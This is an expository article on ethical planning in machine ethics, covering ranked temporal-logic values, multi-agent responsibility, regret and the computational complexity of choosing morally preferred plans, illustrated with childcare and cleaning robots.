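# Shared values, perfect information and deterministic actions in ethical planning, and what changes without them

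## Ethical planners and their three simplifying assumptions

Ethical planning is a branch of machine ethics that deals with whole courses of action rather than single acts. In computer science, a planner is a program that takes a description of a situation and works out a sequence of actions that leads to a desired result. An ethical planner also ranks the possible sequences by how well they satisfy a set of moral values, such as leaving other people's property alone or sharing things equally. The agents in the literature's examples are often robots, such as one that delivers blood in a hospital and one that looks after children. Zhong, Song and colleagues, in *Computational Machine Ethics* (2025), describe the wider field as integrating moral philosophy into an agent's decision-making.

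In *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values* (2023), Grandi, Lorini and Parker present a model in which several agents act at the same time and a ranked list of values determines which of their plans is best. In their conclusion, they name three simplifying assumptions: all agents have the same values, information is perfect, and actions are fully deterministic, which means that the same actions in the same situation always have the same result. They concede that these conditions will not always be practical and say that they intend to relax them.

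### From one goal to many values

Ethical planners build on classical planning, the simplest version of the planning problem. A *state* is a complete description of the world at one moment. Planners usually store it as a list of propositions, basic statements such as "the robot has toy 1" that are either true or false, so n propositions allow 2ⁿ states. An *action* has a precondition, which must hold before an agent can carry it out, and effects, which change the state. The *goal* is a condition on the last state. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that an agent can carry out in order from the starting state to reach a state where the goal holds. If the robot has toy 1 and the goal is for a child named Adam to have it, the single action "move toy 1 from the robot to Adam" is a plan.

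A classical plan either reaches its goal or fails, which is a problem for ethics because moral values can conflict. If a programmer combined all the values into one goal, the planner would find no plan whenever two of them clashed, but a robot in the middle of a corridor still has to do something, even if it only stands still. In *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022) call such a case a moral conflict, meaning that no plan of any length satisfies every value in the set. They first suggest that the agent temporarily forget as few values as possible so that it can satisfy the rest together.

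Dropping as few values as possible is a poor guide because it ignores how important each value is. If an agent can satisfy only one of "do not kill humans" and "do not leave the door open", dropping either one counts as minimal. Grandi and his co-authors therefore sort values into levels of importance, so that an agent considers less important values only when the more important ones do not decide between its options.

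### Writing values as formulas

Some values concern the final state, such as "both children have a toy when the robot has finished", while others concern what happens along the way, such as "nobody ever takes a toy from someone else". A goal about the final state can express only the first kind. The Toulouse model instead evaluates the complete *history*, which consists of the states at times 0 to k and the action each agent performs between one state and the next.

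For statements about histories the model uses LTLf, linear temporal logic over finite traces. The language has the ordinary connectives "not", "and" and "or", and four temporal operators:

| Formula | Name | When it holds at a given moment |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | next | there is a next moment, and φ holds then |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ holds now or at some later moment, and φ holds at every moment before that |
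| F φ | eventually | φ holds now or at some later moment |
| G φ | always, or henceforth | φ holds now and at every later moment up to the end |

Only X and U are basic. F φ is short for ⊤ U φ, where ⊤ is a statement that is always true, and G φ is short for ¬(⊤ U ¬φ), "it never happens that φ fails". The definition of G in the Toulouse papers lacks the inner negation sign, evidently by mistake. In the 2023 version, the language also contains statements of the form do(i, a), which are true when agent i performs action a.

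FG φ holds when there is some moment from which φ stays true until the end. Because histories are finite, this is the case exactly when φ is true in the last state, so FG φ means "when the plan is over, φ".

Finiteness also affects how "next" is evaluated in a plan's last state. In their 2022 paper, Grandi and colleagues give the example of a complex temporal value that requires closing external doors immediately after opening them if the weather is cold. One could write this as G((cold ∧ open) → X ¬open). A plan that ends with a door open on a cold day violates this formula, since there is no next state in which the door could be shut.

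Grandi and colleagues acknowledge that their system is less able to express values that people satisfy to a degree, because a formula is either true or false of a history. However, the system is neutral between moral theories, since a formula can describe a state of affairs, as a consequentialist would want, or prohibit a type of action, as a deontologist would.

### Two ways of ranking histories

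A *value base* is a sequence of sets of formulas, Ω = (Ω₁, …, Ωₘ), with the most important values in Ω₁ and the least important in Ωₘ. Sat(Ωₙ, H) is the set of values at level n that history H satisfies. Both orderings in the model are lexicographic. They compare two histories at level 1 first and move to level 2 only if the histories are equal at level 1, and so on.

The *qualitative* ordering compares histories by set inclusion. History H₂ is strictly better than H₁ if, at the first level where their satisfied sets differ, Sat(Ωₙ, H₁) is a proper subset of Sat(Ωₙ, H₂). If neither set at that level contains the other, the histories are incomparable, regardless of what they satisfy at lower levels. If the sets are the same at every level, the histories are equally good.

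The *quantitative* ordering replaces the sets with their sizes. At the first level where the number of satisfied values differs, the history with the larger number ranks higher. Any two histories are then comparable. Suppose that at level 1 one history satisfies only value a, and another satisfies b and c. The qualitative ordering does not rank them, but the quantitative ordering ranks the second higher. Every strict qualitative preference is also a quantitative one, because a proper subset always has fewer members than the set containing it. Counting also decides the cases that inclusion leaves open, but only by treating all values at the same level as interchangeable.

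Which ordering to use is partly a moral question. Grandi and colleagues introduce counting because incomparability is not always desirable, but they also consider incomparability useful for ethical dilemmas, where a forced ranking may be falsely precise. They reject numerical weights, a popular alternative in planning with many objectives, because enough minor values such as politeness could outweigh a major one such as safety. In a lexicographic ordering, no number of level-2 values can make up for a loss at level 1.

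### Two toys and two children

The running example in the 2023 paper is a childcare robot, Rob, who looks after Adam and Beth. The full domain has four toys. It has 12 propositions Has(i, A), one for each agent i and toy A, and 24 actions Move(i, j, A), one for each way of moving toy A from agent i to a different agent j. A further action, *skip*, does nothing. A move succeeds exactly when agent i has the toy and no other agent tries to take it from i at the same moment. If another agent does, the toy stays where it is.

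The value base has three levels:

- *Subsistence* (level 1) contains two values, FG AtLeast(toys, Adam, 1) and FG AtLeast(toys, Beth, 1). At the end, each child has at least one toy.
- *Property* (level 2) is G ¬do(i, Move(j, l, A)) for every toy A and all agents with i ≠ j and j ≠ l. Nobody ever moves a toy away from someone else, though agents may give away their own.
- *Equality* (level 3) is FG EqShare(toys, {Adam, Beth}). At the end, there is some number n such that each child has at least n toys and neither has n + 1.

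Suppose now that only toys 1 and 2 are present and that Rob has both. A *joint plan* gives every agent a fixed sequence of actions. In the plan that Grandi and colleagues consider, Rob first gives toy 1 to Adam and then gives toy 2 to Beth, while both children skip twice. The states that follow are easy to list:

- time 0: Has(Rob, 1), Has(Rob, 2)
- time 1: Has(Adam, 1), Has(Rob, 2)
- time 2: Has(Adam, 1), Has(Beth, 2)

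In the last state each child has exactly one toy, so both subsistence values hold, and equality holds with n = 1. Only Rob moves toys, and he moves only his own, so property holds. This joint plan satisfies every value, so it is *non-dominated*, meaning no available plan is strictly preferred to it.

A stricter version of equality, beginning with the temporal operator G, would require equal shares throughout. The plan would violate it because at time 1 Adam has a toy and Beth has none. No plan would satisfy all the values under this version, since Rob can hand over only one toy at a time and the first gift always leaves the children briefly unequal. The children could avoid this if one took a toy at the same moment as Rob gave one to the other, but taking violates property.

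A few other joint plans from the same starting state show how the levels interact:

| Joint plan | Adam has a toy | Beth has a toy | Property | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rob gives each child one toy | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Each child takes one toy from Rob | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Rob gives both toys to Adam | yes | no | yes | no |
| Rob gives both toys to Beth | no | yes | yes | no |
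| Rob keeps both toys | no | no | yes | yes |

The first plan beats the second at level 2. The second beats all the lower-ranked plans at level 1, despite the taking, because subsistence comes before property. Giving both toys to Adam and giving both to Beth are incomparable in the qualitative ordering, since each satisfies a subsistence value that the other violates, but they tie in the quantitative one. Rob keeping both toys comes last, even though it satisfies property and equality, because it satisfies neither value at level 1.

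That last verdict depends on how one divides subsistence into formulas. If level 1 contained a single value, "both children have at least one toy", then giving everything to Adam would satisfy nothing at that level, just like keeping both toys. The two plans would also tie on property, and Rob keeping the toys would rank higher on equality. Whoever writes the value base settles such questions by choosing the formulas, before planning starts.

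With a single toy the values conflict whatever Rob does, and the order of the levels then decides who goes without.

### Where the three assumptions enter

Grandi and colleagues define a planning problem as a triple (γ, s₀, Ω), where γ is the *action theory*, s₀ is the starting state, and Ω is the value base. The action theory states what every action does and under which conditions. To evaluate a joint plan, one applies γ to s₀ step by step to get a history, checks which formulas in Ω are true of that history, and finds its place in the ranking. Each of the assumptions supports a particular part of this procedure.

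Determinism is a property of γ. To get from the state at time t to the state at time t + 1, the model removes every proposition that some performed action makes false and none makes true, and adds every proposition that some action makes true and none makes false. All other propositions stay as they were. The current state and the agents' actions therefore fully determine the next state, even when actions conflict. If Rob tries to give toy 1 to Adam just as Beth tries to take it, Rob always keeps the toy.

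Under perfect information, the planner has a single starting state s₀ and a single theory γ, and both are correct. If Rob did not know whether toy 2 was in his own cupboard or already with Beth, there would be two candidates for s₀, and the same joint plan could lead to two different histories. With a known starting state and deterministic actions, a joint plan Π produces exactly one history. A plan can therefore be a simple list of actions, because a planner who can predict every state in advance gains nothing by checking the state partway through and adjusting.

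The value base Ω has no agent index because all the agents share it. Its single set of levels gives one ranking of histories for Rob, Adam and Beth. If each agent had a separate base, there would be three rankings, and "the best joint plan" would be undefined until someone specified how to combine them or whose to follow.

In this model, "perfect information" covers the state of the world and the effects of actions, but not what other agents plan to do. In game theory, the term normally means that every player can see all the moves made so far. Grandi and colleagues devote a large part of their paper to agents who know nothing of each other's plans and must judge an individual plan by, for instance, its best or worst possible outcome. Such an agent faces many possible histories even though all three assumptions hold. The uncertainty comes entirely from the other agents, because once their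 actions are also given, only one history is possible.

*Deontic filtering* is a proposal for passing an agent's options through a moral filter as part of its decision process. According to *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (2019), the filter presupposes perfect knowledge of the current state and possibly of actual outcomes. The paper describes machine ethics as "quite simple" given such knowledge, but considers that knowledge impossible in practice. Without it, according to the paper, one must be prepared for morally suboptimal behaviour.

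### The cost of comparing and of optimising

Since each joint plan has one history and all histories share one ranking, comparing two joint plans means comparing their histories. A computer can do this quickly. The problem is in P, meaning that an algorithm can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size.

Grandi and colleagues proved this in 2022 for a single agent. Their procedure first generates the history, which takes k applications of the action theory for a plan of length k. It then checks each value on the history by working through the parts of the value's formula. To check "φ until ψ", for example, it goes through the moments in order, looking for one where ψ holds and φ has held at every earlier moment. Each of these operations takes polynomial time, and so does the final comparison, which looks at every value at most once. *Anticipating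 Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (2023) proves that the two main steps, generating the unique history of a joint plan and checking a formula on it, also take polynomial time with several agents.

Checking that a plan is non-dominated is much harder, because it requires ruling out every alternative. In the toy example, each of the three agents has 25 actions at every step, counting *skip*, which makes 25³ = 15,625 combinations for one step and about 244 million joint plans of length two. Grandi and his co-authors show that testing non-dominance is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, however long it takes. The complete problems are the hardest in the class, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them.

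Both halves of that proof are short. For the upper bound, the algorithm compares the plan under test with one rival at a time and reuses the same memory, so it never has to hold more than two plans. For the lower bound, the proof takes a classical planning problem known to be PSPACE-complete, deciding whether some plan of at most k steps reaches the goal, and turns it into an ethical one by making the goal the only value. Any method that could quickly recognise non-dominated plans would then solve the classical problem quickly too. Much of the difficulty arises because the shortest successful plan may be extremely long relative to the problem's description. If k is small enough for an agent to write out any rival plan in full, a better plan is easy to verify once found, although finding it may still be hard.

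Adding ranked values does not move planning into a harder complexity class. Grandi and colleagues take this as a sign that their approach is feasible, though they admit that in practice it may often be impossible to guarantee a non-dominated plan. They also see a benefit in being able to compare plans with little computation, which is that the robot can explain its choices. When someone asks why it chose one plan over another, it can always name the value, or set of values at one level, that made the difference.

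### The same assumptions in other ethical planners

The Toulouse group's earlier model already assumed perfect information and deterministic actions, and it didn't need to assume shared values because it had only one agent. In their 2022 paper, Grandi and colleagues describe a single agent whose actions are deterministic and instantaneous, in a static and known environment. Their example is a robot that delivers blood in a hospital and finds a person standing in its way. The robot can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound an air-horn, which is annoying and, near the operating theatre, dangerous. Its first value is never to do anything dangerous, and its second is never to be annoying. It also has two desires, to reach its destination and to get there without delay.

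The robot's desires rank among its values according to a number the paper calls the degree of morality. At degree 3 the desires come last, so the robot asks politely and arrives late, but it satisfies both of its values and one of its desires. At degree 2 the desires rank above the ban on annoyance, which might suit an urgent delivery to a surgery in progress, and the robot uses the horn. It does not use the horn close to the operating theatre, because the ban on danger still ranks first.

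These verdicts are neat because the action theory gives each action a single outcome. Asking and sounding the horn both always clear the way, though asking causes a delay. The model leaves out the possibility that a person does not hear the request or refuses to move, and the possibility that the robot is mistaken about whether it is near the theatre. If either were included, "ask, then move" would no longer lead to a single history.

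*Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) relies on the same assumptions but takes a quite different approach to ethics. Instead of ranking plans by temporal values, it tests whether a finished plan is permissible under one of several principles from moral philosophy. In its model, every fact and every action has a number for how good or bad it is, and the value of a plan's outcome is the sum of the numbers for the facts that hold in its final state. The model also includes events that happen at fixed times whatever the agent does.

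Their main illustration is the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can pull a lever that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the formal version, *pull* is the only action, and the trolley's advance is an event that occurs at times 1 and 2. At time 1 the trolley enters the track that the lever selects, and at time 2 it kills whoever is on that track.

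The do-no-harm test first runs the plan and lists the harmful facts in the final state. It then replaces some of the actions with an empty action and runs the plan again, repeating this for every possible selection of actions. The plan passes only if every harmful fact is still there at the end of every run. Pulling the lever fails because one man is dead in the final state, and without the pull he is alive. Doing nothing passes, even though five people die, because there is no action whose removal would save them.

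Actions must be deleted in combinations as well as one by one, because an outcome can have more than one cause. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a room lit by both an electric light and a candle, which stays bright unless both are taken away. A plan with 20 actions has 2²⁰ possible selections of actions to delete, slightly more than a million. Verifying do-no-harm is co-NP-complete, which means roughly that a failure is easy to demonstrate, by pointing to a selection whose deletion makes the harm disappear, but there is no known quick way to establish that a plan passes.

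The principle of double effect permits harm as a side effect of doing good, but not as a means to it. Lindner and colleagues turn it into five conditions that a plan must meet: no action in the plan is bad in itself, at least one part of the goal is good, no part is bad, no harm is a means to the goal, and the total value of the final state is positive. For the fourth condition, the test deletes effects instead of actions. If the goal no longer comes about without the harmful effect, the harm was a means.

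Pulling the lever passes. The other five would still survive without the effect "the man on the side track dies", and the plan's final state has a value of 5 − 1 = 4. In the footbridge version of the problem, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. The final state again has a value of 4, but the plan fails for two reasons. Pushing is bad in itself in the model, and the man's death is a means to saving the five, because the trolley kills them if he does not end up dead on the track.

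All of these tests compare the single final state of one run with the single final state of another. Suppose that the lever jams one time in ten. The plan "pull" then has two possible final states, with different people dead in each, and the definitions don't specify which one to compare with the run in which nobody pulls. A similar problem arises if the bystander cannot see whether anyone is standing on the side track, because pulling the lever kills a man from one possible starting state and harms nobody from the other. The model also has a single scale of good and bad for all facts and actions, which has the same role as the shared value base in the Toulouse model. The same three researchers later published a journal article, *Evaluation of the Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (2020), whose abstract, as given in *Felix Lindner Publications*, is almost identical to that of the conference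 paper.

*Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2024) replaces this framework's fixed sequences of actions with strategies, which choose each action based on what has happened so far. Agents still fully know the starting state and how the world works, and each combination of actions in a given state still leads to exactly one next state. The paper also keeps a shared value base "for simplicity", but the agents have no information about one another's values and cannot communicate, so they cannot rely on others having the same values.

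Zhong, Song and Pagnucco (2025), in *Principles2Plan*, address a different difficulty, the labour of writing ethical rules by hand. In their prototype, a person supplies a planning problem and some broad principles, such as beneficence or privacy, and a large language model proposes specific rules for that problem. The person corrects the rules and weights each of their ethical features from 1 to 5. The language model then writes the rules as code, which the system converts into action costs and passes to Fast Downward, a classical planner. In an earlier evaluation, the method generated the code successfully 82.2% of the time, a rate Zhong and colleagues do not consider exceptional. Human review is meant to catch such errors in the rules, but it does not address uncertainty about how the actions will turn out, which a classical planner cannot represent.

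## Choosing a plan without knowing what other agents will do

A central planner directing Rob, Adam and Beth can choose a joint plan and give each of them a part to carry out. Without a central planner, Rob controls only his own actions. In the two-toy example, each child has 25 actions at each of two steps, which makes 625 sequences per child and 390,625 for the pair. Each of Rob's plans is therefore part of 390,625 joint plans. Each joint plan has exactly one history, but Rob does not know which history will occur, so he has to compare sets of histories to rank his own plans.

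### Best cases and worst cases

Grandi and colleagues (2023) begin with two criteria for an agent who knows nothing about the others' plans. A *completion* of an individual plan is any joint plan that contains it. An *optimistic* agent considers plan B at least as good as plan A if some completion of B is at least as good as every completion of A. A *pessimistic* agent considers B at least as good as A if some completion of A is no better than any completion of B. Both definitions use the quantitative ordering, which makes every pair of histories comparable, so the optimist compares the best history of each plan and the pessimist compares the worst. All completions run to a fixed horizon of k steps, and an agent whose plan is shorter skips for the remaining steps.

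With two toys, both in Rob's hands, and a horizon of two steps, four of his plans come out as follows:

| Rob's plan | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Give toy 1 to Adam, then toy 2 to Beth | all values satisfied | no child has a toy, property violated |
| Give toy 1 to Adam, then toy 2 to Adam | all values satisfied | no child has a toy, property violated |
| Do nothing | each child has a toy, property violated | no child has a toy, property violated |
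| Give toy 1 to Adam, then take it back | each child has a toy, property violated | no child has a toy, property violated |

The worst case is the same in every row because the children can block anything Rob does. If he tries to give toy 1 to Adam, Beth may try to take it at the same moment, and the conflict leaves the toy with Rob. Her attempt also violates property, since the formula forbids the action even if it fails. If Rob does nothing, the children can both grab for the same toy and block each other. On a longer horizon, they could also undo a successful gift by returning the toy to Rob. A pessimist treats every combination of the children's actions as possible, even if the children are not malicious, and judges each plan by the most damaging combination, so Rob has no reason to prefer sharing the toys to keeping them.

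The optimist does rank some plans below others. A plan in which Rob takes a toy from a child violates property in all of its completions, including the best, so it ranks below a plan that satisfies every value. Grandi and colleagues conclude that property is not violated if all the agents are optimists. They also write that if Rob's plan does not violate property, neither does its best completion. This is not quite right. When Rob does nothing, the children can get toys only by taking them, and because subsistence ranks above property, they take them in the best completion.

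The second row of the table shows a more serious weakness of optimism. An optimistic Rob rates giving both toys to Adam as highly as sharing them, because Adam could pass toy 1 to Beth while Rob is handing him toy 2. If Adam is also an optimist, he may do nothing, because in his best case Rob gives one toy to each child. Both plans are non-dominated under the optimistic criterion, but together they leave Beth without a toy.

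### Resilient and fragile domains

Grandi and colleagues describe two kinds of planning problem in which one of these criteria fails completely. A domain is *k-resilient* if every individual plan of every agent can be completed into a non-dominated joint plan. A domain is *k-fragile* if every individual plan can be completed into a joint plan that is as bad as any can be.

In a resilient domain, the optimist is indifferent between all plans. Under the quantitative ordering, the non-dominated joint plans all tie for first place. Every individual plan can be completed to one of them, so all individual plans have equally good best cases. The same argument with "worst" in place of "best" shows that a pessimist is indifferent in a fragile domain. The toy-sharing domain is fragile for every horizon if Rob starts with all the toys.

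In some domains, neither the best case nor the worst case gives an agent a reason to choose one plan over another. Suppose two people approach each other in a corridor, each can step to the left or right side of it, and the only value is that they do not end up on the same side. Either choice works if the other person picks the opposite side and fails otherwise, so both choices have the same best case and the same worst case.

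### Active and passive responsibility

Best and worst cases don't show how much the agent contributes to the outcome, so Grandi and colleagues distinguish two forms of responsibility. An agent is *actively responsible* for an outcome if its own actions guarantee that outcome whatever the others do, and some joint plan would have avoided it. The second condition means that no agent is actively responsible for an inevitable outcome. An agent is *passively responsible* if the outcome occurs and the agent could have prevented it by acting differently while everyone else acted the same.

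An agent who is responsible for the violation of a value is *blameworthy* for it. Similarly, an agent deserves active praise for guaranteeing that a value is satisfied, and passive praise if the value is satisfied and the agent could have violated it.

Before acting, an agent can only *anticipate* blame. A plan makes the agent passively blameworthy if the other agents could act in a way that would leave it passively responsible for a violation. The other agents' actions make no difference to active blame.

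The example in the paper is a group of agents who want someone to empty a bin. The domain is resilient, because even if one agent does nothing, somebody else may empty the bin, so an optimist can't decide whether to help. The table sets this case beside Rob's choice between a plan that takes a toy from a child and one that does not:

| Value | Plan | Active praise | Passive praise | Active blame | Passive blame |
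|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bin is emptied | Empty the bin | yes | yes | no | no |
| The bin is emptied | Do nothing | no | no | no | yes |
| Property | Take a toy | no | no | yes | yes |
| Property | Take nothing | no | yes | no | no |

Doing nothing about the bin carries no active blame, since another agent could still empty it. It does carry passive blame, because perhaps nobody else will empty it when the agent could have. The agent can guarantee the result by emptying the bin itself. In the toy example, Rob cannot guarantee that property survives, because a child may take something. But if that happens, no other plan of Rob's would have saved property, so he is not to blame. The pessimist saw no difference between Rob's two plans, but anticipated blame distinguishes them.

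Subsistence is harder to handle. Suppose Rob plans to give toy 1 to Adam and then toy 2 to Beth. If Adam grabs at toy 2 in the second step, Beth ends up without a toy, and Rob could have prevented this by giving her toy 2 first. Rob therefore anticipates passive blame for Beth's lack of a toy, just as he would if he did nothing. The two plans also tie on praise, because even doing nothing can earn Rob passive praise if Beth takes a toy when he could have stopped her with a conflicting move. Neither plan brings active praise or active blame. Under these definitions, responsibility gives Rob a reason not to take toys but no reason to hand them out.

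### Responsibility as a means of coordination

A single agent may be unable to guarantee a value, but a group of agents who all avoid passive responsibility for its violation will succeed if success is possible. *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* proves this using a third notion, *contributive responsibility*. In the paper's example, three men push a car off a cliff when two would have been enough. No man is actively responsible, because one alone could not move the car, and no man is passively responsible, because the other two would have managed without him. Each is contributively responsible because his actions and one other man's were enough together, while the other man's alone were not.

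To prove this, suppose a value fails that the agents could have satisfied. Everyone's actions together guaranteed the failure, but it is not guaranteed when no one's actions are fixed. So if the agents' actions are set aside one agent at a time, at some point the remaining actions must stop guaranteeing the failure. The agent set aside at that point is contributively responsible. The others could then act in some way that makes this agent's plan lead to failure when a different plan would have led to success, so the agent should have anticipated passive responsibility from the start. Therefore, if no agent anticipated it, the value cannot have failed. Each of the men at the cliff would have had warning, since each could foresee a case in which only one other man pushes.

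This result holds without communication, but only if each agent has a plan free of anticipated passive responsibility. Often an agent has no such plan. Rob has none for Beth's subsistence, because whichever toy he moves at each step, Adam could block that toy and leave the other free.

Even when an agent has a plan that avoids passive responsibility, that plan may be a poor one. In the same paper, two cars wait at a junction, and each can move or do nothing at each of two steps. They collide if they move at the same step. If the first car moves at either step, the second might move too, and the first could have avoided the collision by acting differently. The first car can therefore avoid passive responsibility for a collision only by staying still at both steps, but then it is actively responsible for never crossing. A driver who values both safety and getting across needs a way to weigh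 one kind of responsibility against the other.

Contributive responsibility is also all or nothing. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead uses the Shapley value, from game theory, to divide responsibility into shares. An agent's share is the difference it makes when it joins the group, averaged over all the orders in which the agents could join. Each of the three men at the cliff gets a third, because their positions are identical. The paper also covers how agents should choose their strategies if they know that responsibility will be divided this way.

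### The cost of anticipating others

Comparing two joint plans takes polynomial time, but comparing two individual plans is PSPACE-complete under both the optimistic and the pessimistic criterion. Deciding whether a plan makes an agent actively or passively blameworthy for a value is also PSPACE-complete. Grandi and colleagues prove these PSPACE-completeness results with an argument much like the one for testing whether a joint plan is non-dominated.

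As a result, a robot that works alone can no longer explain its choices with little computation, since it may need an enormous search to establish that one plan is better than another. Grandi and colleagues do not define a full ranking of plans by responsibility, but they point out that any reasonable one would be at least as hard to use.

The problem is easier if plans are short enough to write out. *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* shows that anticipating passive responsibility is NP-complete when the other agents' plans are as long as the given plan. NP is the class of problems for which a "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. The proof here is a plan for the other agents and an alternative plan for the agent. To check it, a computer runs the other agents' plan with the agent's given plan and then with the alternative, and confirms that the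 outcome occurs only with the given plan. In the PSPACE result, the horizon is a number in the input, and a number with a few dozen digits can stand for a plan too long for anyone to write down.

NP-complete problems can be hard, but existing planning software can often solve them. The paper outlines a translation into PDDL, the standard input language for planning software. To test for passive responsibility, the programmer duplicates every object to create two copies of the world. The other agents must do the same things in both copies. The agent follows its intended plan in the first copy and can act freely in the second, and the goal is for the bad outcome to occur only in the first. If the planner finds a solution, the agent anticipates responsibility. An agent that is unsure of the starting state must repeat the test for each state it considers possible.

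### Policies and sets of values

Parker and colleagues extend the idea to agents with several values. In their example, a robot named Anna has five tasks in a shopping centre: watering the plants, emptying the bins, cleaning the windows, collecting litter and sweeping the floor. All five are equally important, so the value base has one level. A customer named Ben can help Anna or get in her way, for instance by standing in front of a bin.

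Anna and Ben follow *policies* (called strategies in the paper), which determine each action based on everything that has happened so far. Holding Ben's policy fixed means he keeps the same way of reacting, whereas with a fixed sequence he would do the same things whatever Anna did. So if Anna had approached the bin, he might have stepped aside. To say afterwards what Anna could have achieved, one would need to know how Ben would have reacted, and Parker and colleagues concede that this is a strong demand, particularly if Ben is human. Anna can still plan ahead without knowing this, because she considers every policy Ben could have.

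The model keeps full observability and the shared value base, but Anna does not know that Ben has the same values, so she cannot use hers to predict what he will do.

When several values are at stake, Parker and colleagues reject the idea that Anna is responsible for a set of failures whenever she is responsible for each one separately. Suppose Anna did nothing when she had time to water the plants or empty the bins, but not both. She could have prevented either failure, so combining the separate judgements would make her as responsible as a robot that had time for both tasks.

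Their definition therefore compares what happened with one alternative at a time. Anna is responsible *via* an alternative policy for everything in the value base that is true of the actual history and would have been false under the alternative. This set includes satisfied values as well as violated ones. If she cleaned the windows when she could have watered the plants and emptied the bins, her set is "plants not watered, bins not emptied, windows cleaned". That is less bad than the first two items alone, because the clean windows partly compensate for them. The ranking of such sets subtracts the number of violated values from the number of satisfied ones at each level, starting with the most important.

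### Excuses

Under this definition, Anna may be open to blame whatever she does. Suppose one of her policies completes two tasks if Ben stays near the entrance and none if he stays near the café, and the other does the reverse. Whichever she picks, an accuser may be able to point out afterwards that the other would have been better. Parker and colleagues allow her to answer with an excuse.

A *weak excuse* is some way Ben could have acted in which Anna's policy would have done strictly better than the one the accuser proposes. A *strong excuse* requires her policy to have been better by at least as much as it was actually worse. This sounds fairer, since a small possible gain seems a poor excuse for a large loss, but it leads to circular preferences. The paper demonstrates this with three policies, here called A, B and C, and three ways for Ben to act. The numbers are tasks completed:

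| Anna's policy | Ben's first way | Ben's second way | Ben's third way |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 3 |

If Anna picks B and Ben acts in the first way, she completes three tasks fewer than she would have with A. B never beats A by more than two, so she has no strong excuse for rejecting A and should have preferred it. By the same reasoning, she should prefer B to C and C to A. These preferences form a cycle, so Parker and colleagues use weak excuses instead. An agent bears *inexcusable passive responsibility* for a set if it is responsible for the set via some alternative and has no weak excuse for rejecting that alternative.

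### Regret and the two kinds of responsibility

To choose a policy in advance, Anna needs a single measure of the responsibility she risks with each one. Parker and colleagues use the worst set of failures she could be responsible for in any single history. Combining the failures from all possible histories can make a better policy look worse. In their example, one policy always completes four of five tasks and another always completes three. The first policy misses a different task depending on what Ben does, and in each case a third policy would have completed the missing one. Its combined list of failures is therefore longer, even though it always completes more tasks. Using the smallest responsibility a policy might bring does not work either, because if Ben could make all the tasks impossible, that minimum would be zero for every policy.

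In decision theory, *regret* is the difference between what an agent got and the best it could have got, given what the others did. It is normally a number, but Parker and colleagues define it symbolically, as the set of values and violations that are true of the actual history and false of the better one. The *anticipated regret* of a policy is the worst such set it could lead to. A robot can explain such a set more easily than a number. For instance, it can say that two policies both risk leaving the plants dry when it could have watered them, but that with one of them it would at least have emptied the bins.

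The paper's main results connect the two kinds of responsibility with two familiar standards for a good choice. A policy is non-dominated if no alternative does at least as well against everything Ben might do and better in at least one case.

- A policy minimises passive responsibility exactly when it minimises anticipated regret.
- A policy minimises inexcusable passive responsibility exactly when it is non-dominated.
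- There is always at least one policy that does both.

A small example shows how the standards come apart. Suppose Anna has only three policies, and that Ben either keeps out of her way or stands in the main corridor:

| Anna's policy | Tasks if Ben keeps away | Tasks if Ben is in the corridor | Greatest regret | Non-dominated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious | 4 | 0 | 2 | yes |
| Steady | 3 | 2 | 1 | yes |
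| Careless | 3 | 1 | 1 | no |

Because all the tasks are equally important, the size of a regret is the number of tasks by which Anna falls short of the best policy for Ben's behaviour. The ambitious policy could fall short by two, but it does best if Ben keeps away, so Anna would have an excuse for choosing it and would bear no inexcusable responsibility. The careless policy never falls short by more than one, but it is never better than the steady policy and sometimes worse, so Anna would have no excuse for choosing it. Only the steady policy meets both standards, limiting regret to at most one task and avoiding inexcusable responsibility.

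The first result follows almost directly from the definitions, because the worst set for which an agent can be passively responsible is its anticipated regret. For the second, any alternative that beats a non-dominated policy in one case must lose to it in another, and that other case is an excuse. If some alternative dominates a policy, no such case exists. The third result holds because any policy that dominates a regret-minimising one must also minimise regret. If Anna starts with the careless policy and looks for one that dominates it, she arrives at the steady policy. With finitely many policies, the search always ends.

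Parker and colleagues recommend that agents minimise both kinds of responsibility, but are less sure about regret. If Ben almost never stands in the corridor, the ambitious policy will usually complete more tasks than the steady one, but Anna doesn't know how likely each case is. Parker and colleagues suggest that requiring a non-dominated policy may be enough for some applications.

### Computing responsible policies

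Parker and colleagues leave open how to compute any of this. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) provides algorithms for one value at a time. They use *reactive synthesis*, the automatic construction of policies that work against an unpredictable environment. Researchers in that field distinguish three grades of policy for a goal. A *winning* policy achieves the goal whatever the environment does. A *dominant* policy achieves it in every case where some policy would. A *best-effort* policy is non-dominated for that goal. Every winning policy is dominant and every dominant policy is best-effort, but only best-effort policies are certain to exist.

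Each form of responsibility corresponds to one of these grades. An agent anticipates passive responsibility for an outcome exactly when its policy is not dominant for avoiding it. The agent anticipates inexcusable passive responsibility exactly when its policy is not best-effort for avoiding the outcome. It is actively responsible when its policy is winning for the outcome and the outcome was not inevitable.

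In one example, a robot can water a plant in the morning, in the evening or both, but doesn't know whether or when it will rain. If the aim is for the plant to get water at least once, watering it twice is a winning policy. If the aim is for it to get water exactly once, no policy is certain to succeed. If the robot waters the plant only in the morning and it rains in the evening, the robot is passively responsible for the surplus, since the rain alone would have been enough. It has an excuse, though, because on a dry day its policy would have succeeded and never watering would have failed. Watering only in the morning and never watering are both best-effort policies, and neither is dominant.

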